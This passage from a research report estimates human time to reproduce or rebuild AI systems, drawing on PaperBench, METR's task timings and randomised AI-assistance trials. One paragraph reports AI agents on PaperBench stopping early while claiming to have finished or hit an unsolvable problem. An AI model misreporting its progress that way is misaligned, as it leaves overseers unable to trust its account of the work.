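### Constraints that a rebuild might not have

Other features would have made the scores lower than a well-supported team could achieve.

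Each participant had one GPU, usually an A10. Four of the 12 attempts used a faster A100 because the researchers couldn't get enough A10s, but the researchers still ran every final script on an A10. With more GPUs each, participants could have run a paper's comparisons in parallel instead of waiting or leaving some out.

The part-time schedule probably added some time as well. A person who returns to the code after several days has to remember what they were doing, and that time goes on the timesheet. The experts also had no colleagues to share the work or review the code.

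PaperBench's rubrics cover the experiments in the main body of each paper, so the participants had to spend some of their hours on comparisons with older methods. A team that only wanted the new method could mostly skip those comparisons.

Even the original authors' code is not expected to score 100%, because Starace and colleagues found that it was often incomplete or had bugs, and it lacks the single script that the benchmark requires. The participants' 41.4% should therefore not be compared with an assumed 100% for the original authors. How much of the gap this explains is unclear without a score for the authors' code under the same rules.

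The net effect of these biases can't be calculated. The bias from AI assistance and the addendum would be largest for people who had neither, while the bias from the single GPU would be largest for papers with many long runs. For a team with plenty of hardware but no AI and no access to the authors, the published score could be too high or too low.

### Why the score gives no completion time

Dividing the 48 hours by the fraction completed doesn't give a reliable estimate of how long a complete reproduction takes, because the result depends on which score is used. The overall score of 41.4% gives 116 hours, the 72.4% for code gives 66, and the 8.9% for results gives 539. All three estimates come from the same work by the same people, and there is no good reason to prefer any of them.

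The calculation assumes that every point takes equally long to earn, but the rubrics weight requirements by importance, not difficulty. Implementing the main components of a method may earn a large share of the points within a few days, while getting a single result to match may take weeks and add only a few more. People who know they will get partial credit also have a reason to earn the easy points first.

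No attempt was finished, so an extrapolation can't be checked against a real completion time. If success means a perfect score, the three main attempts are censored at 48 hours, the fourth at 24 hours, and the remaining eight at whatever point they stopped after their first week. A Kaplan–Meier estimate from these data would show 100% of attempts still open at the end, with no indication of when the first might succeed.

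The 48 hours also include an unknown amount of unattended machine time, so even a correct extrapolation of the score wouldn't show how much labour an organisation needs.

Starace and colleagues say that replicating one of these papers takes human experts at least several days of work. Their baseline supports that minimum. It is also consistent with DeepMind's rule of thumb of a few hundred hours, but doesn't confirm it.

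### AI agents since 2025

The AI scores in the original study are now outdated. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main test, 21.0% over the 20 papers in runs of up to 12 hours, while o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers prevented them from stopping and told them to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4%, and tripling its time to 36 hours raised it only to 26.0%, according to The Decoder. In the 36-hour run, o1 earned 1.4% of the credit for matching results.

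Chen and colleagues report higher scores for AiScientist, a system in which several AI agents divide the work and share notes and results through files. The agents had 24 hours and one GPU for each paper.

| System | Average over 20 papers |
|---|---|
| AiScientist with the model GLM-5 | 33.7% |
| AiScientist with the model Gemini-3-Flash | 30.5% |
| OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.5 | 29.5% |

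These scores are all below the humans' 41.4%, but it doesn't follow that AI agents are still worse at this task. Chen and colleagues graded the submissions with a newer model, GPT-5.4, which may grade more strictly or more leniently than o3-mini. Their comparison also doesn't include more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of papers matters even more. AiScientist with GLM-5 scored between 8% and 61% on individual papers, averaging 11% on its three worst and 56% on its three best. A human average over three papers could depend just as heavily on which three they were. o1 scored 26.6% on the papers in the human baseline, close to its 26.0% in the 36-hour test, which is some evidence that those papers were not unusually easy, at least for an AI system. But people may find different papers difficult than AI systems do, and the participants had chosen papers that suited them.

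OpenAI has tested its own models on a smaller version of PaperBench, which has ten papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of external data and gives the models no internet access. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below the company's previous best, and later that GPT-5.2-Codex had set a new high among its models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced its set of tests for AI research ability with a new one that doesn't include PaperBench. It said it wanted more realistic tasks for newer models. It also said that two other tests had become too easy or contained unsolvable problems, but it didn't say this about PaperBench.

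UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests more recent models on similar work in other sciences. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and each is based on one key claim in a published paper. Ten AI configurations, including one with GPT-6 Astra, had average scores between 27.5% and 59.1%. The most successful configuration scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. These scores can't be compared with PaperBench's, but they are further evidence that an average partial score is a poor guide to the number of complete reproductions.

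The experts who built these tasks spent about ten hours on each, which included writing their own working reproduction as well as writing and testing the rubric. They chose the claims themselves, after checking that the available software and computers could handle them. The figure is therefore more useful as an estimate of how long it takes to create such a task than of how long a reproduction takes when somebody else has picked the paper.

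### The cost of checking an attempt

In early trials of PaperBench, experts needed tens of hours to grade a single submission. The researchers had divided the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes, but the average rubric has 416 items, which would take up to 104 hours at that rate. Grading an attempt could therefore take about as long as the 48 hours spent making it.

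This is why Starace and colleagues used an AI judge. Grading a submission with o3-mini cost about $66, while they estimated that an expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. That assumption is at the low end of their experience. The judge's overall F1 score was 0.83 on hand-graded attempts at five papers, and they acknowledge that it is less accurate than an expert.

Each rubric also took several weeks and many tens of hours of labour to complete, and the researchers found it hard to train other people to write them well enough. Extending the human baseline to three 48-hour attempts at all 20 papers would take 2,880 recorded hours, and grading the 60 submissions would take another 1,800 if experts spent 30 hours on each.

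A team rebuilding a lost method wouldn't need to grade its work in this much detail. If the old model's test scores had survived, the team could train a new model, compare its scores with the old ones, and check the code only if they disagreed. But it would have no AI judge for that check, and an expert reading unfamiliar code would have less time for the rebuild. Any labour estimate that counts only the hours spent producing a submission leaves out this checking.

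## Timed expert work on bounded machine learning engineering tasks

PaperBench's participants started with an empty folder and never saw the grading criteria. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has timed experts under easier conditions. The experts get a computer with the software already working, written instructions and usually some starting code or data, and a program scores their results. This preparation can remove a large part of the work in a reproduction, since students in the study by Storks and colleagues spent up to nearly 30 hours on setup alone. It also removes most of the doubt about what counts as success.

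### Eight hours of research engineering

In November 2024, Wijk and colleagues at METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems that they call environments. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes them as problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, which is a lower standard than finishing them.

Two of the seven tasks resemble parts of a rebuild. In one, "Fix Embedding", participants receive a language model in which the numbers that represent pieces of text are in the wrong order, and they have to recover as much of the model's original performance as they can. The score is log(loss − 1.5), where the loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, cutting the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 lowers the score by 0.69, and so does cutting it from 2.5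 to 2.0. Participants can therefore keep improving their score late in the day with small reductions in loss.

"Scaling Law Experiment" is about planning a large training run from small ones. Participants choose a network's width and number of training steps for a budget of 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. They may experiment only with runs of fewer than 10¹⁶ operations, a fiftieth of that budget. Their score combines the loss their settings achieve with the error in their prediction of that loss. An organisation with the resources for only one full-size attempt at rebuilding a model would have to make the same kind of judgement.

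The other five involve speeding up a training script, writing fast code for a graphics processor, building a text predictor without division or exponentiation, turning the small language model GPT-2 into a chatbot, and getting GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR used RE-Bench in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to help calculate time horizons. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. They counted each RE-Bench environment as an eight-hour task and set its passing score at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it.

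Participants were told to get the best score they could in eight hours, so that figure doesn't measure how long they needed. If scores were spread evenly around the average, half of the people who worked for eight hours would miss the passing score. Anyone planning a rebuild would have to allow more than a day for each person to reach that score. Participants could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the human scores.

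### Contractors without AI tools

Most of the longer tasks behind the time horizons come from another METR collection, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). The full collection has 189 tasks in 78 groups of similar tasks, according to *Think Fast*. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, which range from one minute to 30 hours. In a typical 56-minute task, the contractor works out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial simulation 30 times as fast by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

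For HCAST, METR recruited contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. These checks make HCAST more useful than RE-Bench or PaperBench for estimating how long unaided work takes.

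Contractors worked towards a target score and earned bonuses for reaching it and for beating other contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues kept only the 286 successful attempts. They report 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench combined in the main text, and about 460 in the appendix on HCAST. The success rate was therefore 51% or 62%.

Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many of them were weak evidence about the task. Contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving to a task that suited them better. Although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task, the contractors' own time horizon came to only about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low. An employee whose job was to rebuild a training program would have less reason to quit after an hour.

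Even so, leaving out failed attempts makes the times too short. Kwa and colleagues expect this to matter most for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised AI systems' time horizons by 28–47%. A time horizon is a length of human work, so the human times for tasks near those horizons must have risen by roughly as much. An AI system wrote nearly all the code for the analysis, and METR had not confirmed the result when it was posted. This correction is modest compared with the other uncertainties. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

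Timed HCAST tasks have fewer than four successful attempts each on average, so one unusually fast or slow person can considerably change a task's measured length. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people in METR's sample were too few and too similar to its own staff. The small number of attempts is a problem for any use of the data, but the similarity matters less here because an organisation rebuilding AI training code would probably hire from much the same group.

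METR's geometric mean also gives less weight to slow attempts than the ordinary mean. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, their geometric mean is 4 hours and their ordinary mean is about 4.7. An organisation with many such tasks would have to pay for an average of about 4.7 hours per task.

The recorded time includes work other than solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port.

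### Few measured times for long tasks

The longest tasks are the most relevant to a rebuild, but METR has timed people on very few of them. METR (2026) published an enlarged task collection in January 2026, with the following changes:

| | Original collection, March 2025 | Enlarged collection, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

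The share of long tasks with measured times fell from 43% to 16% (five of 31), and METR used estimates for the other 26. The five may include RE-Bench environments, whose eight-hour length is only the time participants were given. In the original collection, researchers estimated missing times partly from trial runs that didn't follow the rules for timed attempts and partly from the lengths of similar tasks.

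METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the tasks driving its original results mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. It updated the collection again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks have estimated human times far longer than those in the original collection. Such estimates are expert guesses and weak evidence of how long people take.

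Measured times are scarce because collecting them takes many hours of paid work. Three attempts at a 100-hour task would take 300 hours if everyone finished, and more than half of the attempts might fail. By comparison, the more than 800 human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' study took 2,529 hours in total.

### The same issues, with and without knowledge of the code

Kwa and colleagues also compared contractors with people who already knew the code. They took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from a code repository that METR used for its own analysis. The staff who maintained the repository had recorded how long each issue took them. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it, making six tasks.

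Contractors then attempted some of the same work. The maintainers reviewed the contractors' work as they would a colleague's, scoring it 1 if they could accept it unchanged, 0.75 if it was acceptable despite small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published times.

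| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 | 88 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The range covers only these four tasks. The other two have no contractor times, and one of them took a maintainer 235 minutes, far longer than any of the four. The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task.

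The lowest ratio, 5.7, is a lower bound because the contractor on issue 8 spent 113 minutes on a change that the maintainers couldn't yet accept. On the three issues where the contractors' work was acceptable, the ratio was between 14 and 19.

The gap in completion times can have little to do with how difficult the work is. Issue 11, for example, required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer knew what to write and needed at most five minutes, while the contractor needed more than an hour and a half.

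The gap may be better described as a roughly constant amount of extra time than as a ratio. Contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on all four issues, about 80 on average, whether the maintainer had needed 5 minutes or 20. This would be expected if each contractor first spent more than an hour learning the code and then worked at a fairly normal pace. The choice of description matters more for longer tasks. With 80 extra minutes, a contractor would finish the 235-minute issue in a little over five hours. If contractors always took ten times as long, which is about the ratio of the total times in the table, the same issue would take them 39 hours.

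Some further evidence in the same study supports the view that unfamiliarity with the code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real issues in public software. Other people had already estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at less than 15 minutes, and between two and three hours on two tasks estimated at one to four hours. Their unfamiliarity therefore seems to have mattered much less on the longer tasks. However, the comparison relies on estimates and includes only two long tasks. A rewrite that touches every part of a large program could require people to learn new code throughout, and the time spent learning would then grow with the task.

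The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with the code. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so the maintainers may have been better at this kind of work. Some contractors also had to find out what DVC (a tool the repository used) was, or remind themselves what bootstrapping meant in statistics. Someone who had used both elsewhere would have been faster even without having seen the repository.

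METR takes the contractors' times as the better guide to the difficulty of its tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or freelancer two hours, and says that its times probably overestimate how long a professional would take in their normal job. In a reconstitution, though, everyone may be a newcomer. If the people who maintained the old training code have left, nobody can make a fix in the five minutes a maintainer would take, so the newcomers' times are the right ones at first. They become less suitable as the team learns the code or writes its own.

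Contractors unfamiliar with the code were also slower and less consistent than maintainers at checking work. They took 8 minutes on average to score an attempt at an issue, while maintainers took 3.5. Different maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, but contractors' scores correlated at 50–60%, so a team of newcomers could disagree about whether a repair was correct.

### Speeding up training code

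Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and the model must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026.

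Anthropic reports all of these figures itself. It doesn't say how many people it timed, if any, or whether they had seen the code before. It also warns that a speedup's size depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the multiples shouldn't be read as speedups of real training.

Another METR project, on the NanoGPT speedrun, shows how much the starting point matters. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about the work involved and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, although METR calls the number very uncertain.

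A fourfold speedup equals about 139 successive speedups of 1%. Anthropic's researcher would take two to three and a half minutes on average for each of these, several hundred times faster than the speedrun's volunteers. A difference in skill is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Code that nobody has tuned may contain a few obvious inefficiencies that account for most of the possible gain, whereas the volunteers had already made most of the easy improvements. A time for "optimising training code" therefore can't be interpreted without a description of the code.

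Making slow code faster could still be a good use of a day for a team rebuilding a system. If a faithful but inefficient program takes 12 hours per test run, a fourfold speedup cuts that to three hours. The average wait for the debugging search in the earlier example would then fall from 198 hours on one machine to about 50.

### Are these times a lower bound for a rebuild?

METR's times can reasonably be treated as minimums for rebuilding a published system. People doing that would have to do similar engineering, but first they would have to set up the software, find the data and decide which parts of an unclear description mattered. They also couldn't be sure that an old result could be recovered, whereas somebody has completed each of METR's tasks. The best PaperBench attempts, which included more of this work, earned only 41.4% of the credit after 48 recorded hours.

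Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a test, such as unclear feedback and resources that can't be replaced. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than eight. They would expect writing a good research paper to have between nine and 15. A reproduction with only one chance to use a large computing cluster would have several features that METR's tasks mostly lack. Most mistakes lost contractors only the time needed to correct them, but a mistake in a long training run can waste the whole run.

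However, some of the time on METR's tasks is spent on work that a rebuild might not need. Participants in RE-Bench try to get the best possible score, while a team that only wants a lost model back can stop when the new one performs as well as the old. The difference is even larger when the original work was a search for something new. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. At 16 hours for each 1%, the 33-fold speedup would take about 5,600 hours. People with the record of the 82 successful steps could skip the failures, so they would probably need far less time. Similarly, two researchers worked for about a week on an open problem in AI safety that Anthropic describes, and closed roughly 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best achievable one. Repeating a good method that was already documented would probably take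 far less time than finding it.

Adding up times for separate tasks can also overstate the total. Suppose a rebuild has ten parts, and a contractor new to the code would need four hours for each, including 80 minutes to learn how the code works. Ten contractors would need 40 hours in total, while one person doing all ten parts would need 28 because they would learn the code only once. Excluding the time needed to combine the parts, a sum of METR-style times would therefore be 12 hours too high.

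The total is most likely to be too low for the work of combining the parts. METR's typical example of a task that takes many hours and can't be split between people is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The table above includes the few times METR measured for tasks of that length. So the contractors' times are reasonable minimums for newcomers doing a well-defined piece of engineering, as long as the rebuild needs that piece. For a whole training system, they leave out the work of debugging the parts together, and Rahtz spent far longer on debugging than on writing his first version.

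## Randomised comparisons of reproduction with and without AI help

METR barred AI tools from its HCAST tasks, so its times describe unaided work but don't show how much slower it was than work with AI. Measuring that difference requires randomly assigning attempts to be made with or without AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on published papers. Its unaided attempts are also a rare recent record of how skilled people fare at reproducing results without generative AI.

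### Fifty sessions with a three-hour limit

Nadgir and colleagues chose 20 papers and picked one result from each, such as a forecasting model's error on a particular dataset. Ten of the papers had won awards at AI conferences and ten came from the social sciences. Five of the researchers, all with a master's degree in data science and experience of similar work, then tried to reproduce these results by running the original authors' code.

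Each of the five people worked on ten papers, five with AI and five without, in a random order, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three people attempted each paper separately, at least one with AI and at least one without. Nobody attempted a paper they had come across while choosing the set.

In the assisted sessions, people used Codex CLI, an OpenAI program in which an AI model (here GPT-5.4) runs commands and edits files by itself. In the other 25 sessions, they could search the web and read documentation and forums, but could not use any generative AI. They added a code to every Google search to suppress the AI summaries.

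The researchers timed each session from start to end, excluding lunch and similar breaks. The recorded times therefore include waiting for programs to finish, although the researchers had tried to choose papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computing. People stopped after three hours if they had no result.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the paper | 11 | 15 |
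| Match within tolerance | 4 | 3 |
| Failed at the three-hour limit | 5 | 0 |
| Failed for another reason | 5 | 7 |
| Total sessions | 25 | 25 |

The tolerance for matching a published number was generous. If the first run missed the number, the evaluator ran the code twice more and calculated a 95% prediction interval from the three results. With only three runs, this interval extends about five standard deviations either side of their average, so accuracies of 79.0%, 79.2% and 79.4% would match any published value between about 78.2% and 80.2%.

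Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The difference in success rates was much less clear. People matched 60% of the targets without AI and 72% with it, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 55% of the time. Among sessions that ended before the limit, the rates were 75% without AI and 72% with it. The median time to match a target without AI was under three hours, even if all ten failures count as unfinished, because 15 of the 25 attempts succeeded.

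Nadgir and colleagues give one ratio for both fields because they had too few sessions to test whether the effect differed between them. The machine learning papers may have been harder. At least one person matched the target for each of the ten social science papers, but for only eight of the ten machine learning papers. Nobody got a usable result for one of the other two, which was on defences against images that trick a neural network. The unaided times for machine learning alone could therefore be longer than those for both fields combined.

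The researchers also used an AI model to help search the session logs for blockers, meaning obstacles that held up the work. People working alone left 11 of 60 blockers unresolved. In the sessions it completed on its own, the AI agent at least partly resolved 112 of 114. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a person might not have had many of the agent's blockers, such as mistaking a slow installation for a frozen one. A fairer comparison covers the 39 cases in which the agent and a person met the same type of blocker on the same paper. The agent recovered more fully in 11 cases and the person in six, and they did equally well in the other 22. On four papers, the agent repaired missing or broken files that people had been unable to get past.

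### How the model separates AI from papers and people

Comparing the average times of the two groups could be misleading, since one group might happen to contain harder papers or slower people. Nadgir and colleagues fitted a fixed-effects model to allow for this:

log(duration) = α + β × M + γ(paper) + δ(person) + ε

M is 1 for a session without AI and 0 for a session with it. Each paper has its own γ, which is larger for papers that take longer, and each person has their own δ. ε is the variation these terms don't explain. Because the model uses logarithms, it assumes that working without AI multiplies the time by the same factor, exp(β), for every paper and person. The estimate of β was 0.7485, which makes that factor 2.11.

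In a hypothetical example, working without AI doubles everyone's time, paper 2 takes three times as long as paper 1, and Ben takes 1.5 times as long as Ana.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 60 minutes, without AI | 45 minutes, with AI |
| Paper 2 | 90 minutes, with AI | 270 minutes, without AI |

The average time is 165 minutes without AI and 67.5 with it. The ratio of these averages, 2.4, is too high because the slower person did the harder paper without AI. The model instead gives √((60 × 270) / (90 × 45)), which is 2. Each person and each paper appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so differences between people and between papers cancel out. Nadgir and colleagues' sessions are not so evenly matched, but the regression makes the same kind of adjustment.

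A limit of 180 minutes would have stopped Ben before he finished paper 2. Recording his time as 180 minutes instead of 270 lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.63. The real estimate has the same bias, because five unaided sessions and no assisted sessions hit the limit, and the model treats those five as if they had taken exactly 180 minutes.

Nobody knows how long those five would have taken, and some may have been impossible. Ignoring the adjustment for papers and people, the ratio would have been about 2.4 if they had needed six hours each, and about 3.3 if they had needed 30. Chance adds further uncertainty, since there were only five evaluators. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8, which doesn't account for the limit.

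### What the evaluators did not have to do

The evaluators ran existing code, and the researchers chose papers for which this looked feasible. Each paper had public code, directly downloadable data and any trained models it needed, and its target looked achievable on a single GPU. The rules allowed evaluators to change file paths, settings and library versions to get the code running, but not its scientific logic.

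Some targets, such as the number of dialogues in a dataset, didn't require training a model. In one assisted session, the agent estimated that training all 40 models for a paper would take more than ten days, so it and the evaluator agreed to use models that the authors had already trained. Anyone without the trained models would have to do that training, and a three-hour session doesn't show whether they would succeed.

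Award-winning papers may be better documented than most. Because the evaluators co-wrote the study, they could have unintentionally worked harder in one condition than the other. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this risk and have published detailed logs of the sessions. The evaluators also couldn't verify that a result was correct, because they could only compare it with the published value. They could have matched that value using an incorrect method, or failed to match it because it was wrong.

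Writing the code again takes much longer. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports that a team spent about 45 hours in total replicating a 1996 study with new code written by hand. That total covered several tables and a figure rather than a single number, and it included time lost because team members had chosen different variable names and software libraries. This single study doesn't show how much time the original code would have saved, but three hours is clearly too low an estimate for a reimplementation.

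### The AI Replication Games

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger trial, which found no advantage for people with AI. For the AI Replication Games, seven one-day events in 2024, Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a social science study with its code and data.

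| Type of team | Teams | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | No AI tools |
| AI-assisted | 35 | Free to use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked |
| AI-led | 35 | Had to work through ChatGPT without reading the study, data or code themselves |

Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen numbers, look for errors in the code and propose two further checks on the findings. The organisers had already reproduced all the numbers with minimal changes to the code, so the teams' reruns were even more likely to succeed than those in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment.

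Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the numbers about equally often, and the human-only teams' success rate was 57 percentage points higher than the AI-led teams'. The later journal version, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), gives a 37% success rate for AI working autonomously. If the 57-point gap still holds in that version, human-only teams succeeded about 94% of the time, so even an excellent AI assistant would have had little room to improve the success rate. It could still have saved time, and teams logged how long the reproduction took, but speed was not one of the trial's three main outcomes.

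Human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams. This is mildly encouraging for people who have to rebuild a system without AI, because errors that don't crash the program caused some of Rahtz's longest delays. However, the assisted teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and teams with newer models might not be at the same disadvantage.

### Developers on projects they knew well

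METR's first randomised trial found an effect in the opposite direction to Nadgir and colleagues'. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each of 246 tasks on these projects to be done with or without permission to use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

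The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys, such as one from May 2026 in which people reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

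METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without it. The missing tasks are probably those where AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks the true effect is likely to be larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

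The table expresses the results of all three experiments that measured time as the ratio of unaided to assisted time. A ratio below 1 means people were faster without AI.

| Experiment | Work | Unaided ÷ assisted time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Tasks on familiar projects | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| METR's follow-up, returning developers | Tasks on their own projects | 1.22 | 0.92–1.61 |
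| METR's follow-up, new developers | Tasks on their own projects | 1.04 | 0.92–1.18 |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Reruns of unfamiliar code | 2.11 | 1.6–2.8 |

### Why the ratio varies

One likely reason is how well people knew the code. After five years on a project, a developer has the software installed and knows where everything is. Nadgir and colleagues' evaluators had read no more than the abstract of each paper, and they found the agent most useful for the work newcomers have to do. They said it helped them set up the software in all 25 assisted sessions, run the code in 23 and find the main scripts in 20. Having to learn the code probably also slowed METR's contractors, and an AI agent can do much of that work.

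The AI had also improved. Becker and colleagues' developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which needed more supervision than the agents of 2026. In a separate test by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4, at the setting used in their experiment, correctly reran the code of 38 of 39 papers without human help. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, it also did everything except two setup steps that the rules reserved for people. The ratio of 2.11 therefore mostly compares a person with an AI agent. It may understate the labour that AI saves, since a person can do something else while the agent works.

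No trial separates these two explanations. That would require giving the same AI system to people who know the code and people who don't.

In a rebuild, the ratio of 2.11 applies at most to getting existing code to run. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that savings on the tasks people choose to do with AI overstate the gain across all their work. For example, if a project takes 100 hours with AI, and AI halves the time for the work done in 50 of those hours but doesn't speed up the rest, the project would take 150 hours without AI, a ratio of 1.5.

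The ratio could be higher or lower than 2.11 for writing new code. In a separate test by Nadgir and colleagues, AI agents succeeded 95% of the time when they made a targeted repair to the original code, compared with 68% when they rewrote it from scratch. The gap was almost the same on the 26 papers where agents had tried both. AI help may therefore be less dependable in a reimplementation, but it could also save more time because there is far more code to write. Multiplying the hours in PaperBench's human baseline by 2.11 to correct for participants' use of AI assistants would be unjustified, because those participants were doing different work with older tools.

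### People who have become used to AI

The unaided sessions show how fast people worked at the time of each experiment. Someone who has let AI write and debug their code for several years might be slower without it, because they have forgotten those skills or never learned them. Brodeur and colleagues mention a growing literature on the erosion of expertise, but neither their trial nor the other experiments here tested for it. The experiments varied whether people had AI for a task, not how much they had relied on it before.

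METR's follow-up shows that many developers dislike working without AI. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This reluctance doesn't mean they have lost skill. A developer may refuse to spend 20 hours on a task because AI would cut it to two, even if the task would also have taken them 20 hours before AI existed.

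The ratios can't settle the matter either, because a ratio can rise if assisted work gets faster or if unaided work gets slower. On the central estimates, the returning developers' ratio rose from below 1 to 1.22. METR attributes the change to better AI tools, which is the more natural explanation. But the ratio would have risen by the same amount if the developers' assisted times had stayed the same and they had become about 45% slower without AI. Comparing their unaided times from the two trials wouldn't show which had happened, because they chose their own tasks and had become more selective about them.

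A better test would be to time people on a fixed set of tasks without AI, then again on similar tasks, also without AI, after a year of heavy AI use. People would also need time to practise, since someone who struggles for the first three hours might recover most of their old speed within a few weeks. A rebuild that lasts months would allow that, but the three-hour sessions in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment did not.

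## Estimating how long a human rebuild would take

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long people would need to rebuild a lost AI system without help from AI. The reproduction studies mostly timed single papers or short tasks, while a training system has many parts that must work together. METR (2026) similarly criticizes tests of AI research ability because most report no human baseline, or only one at 8 or 40 hours. The time to rebuild a whole system therefore has to be inferred, and the inferences below are this report's own.

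### The closest published estimates

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario about very fast AI progress, estimates how long people working without AI would take to get from one level of AI capability to the next. These estimates have to include time for discovering new methods, whereas a rebuild would only have to recover existing ones.

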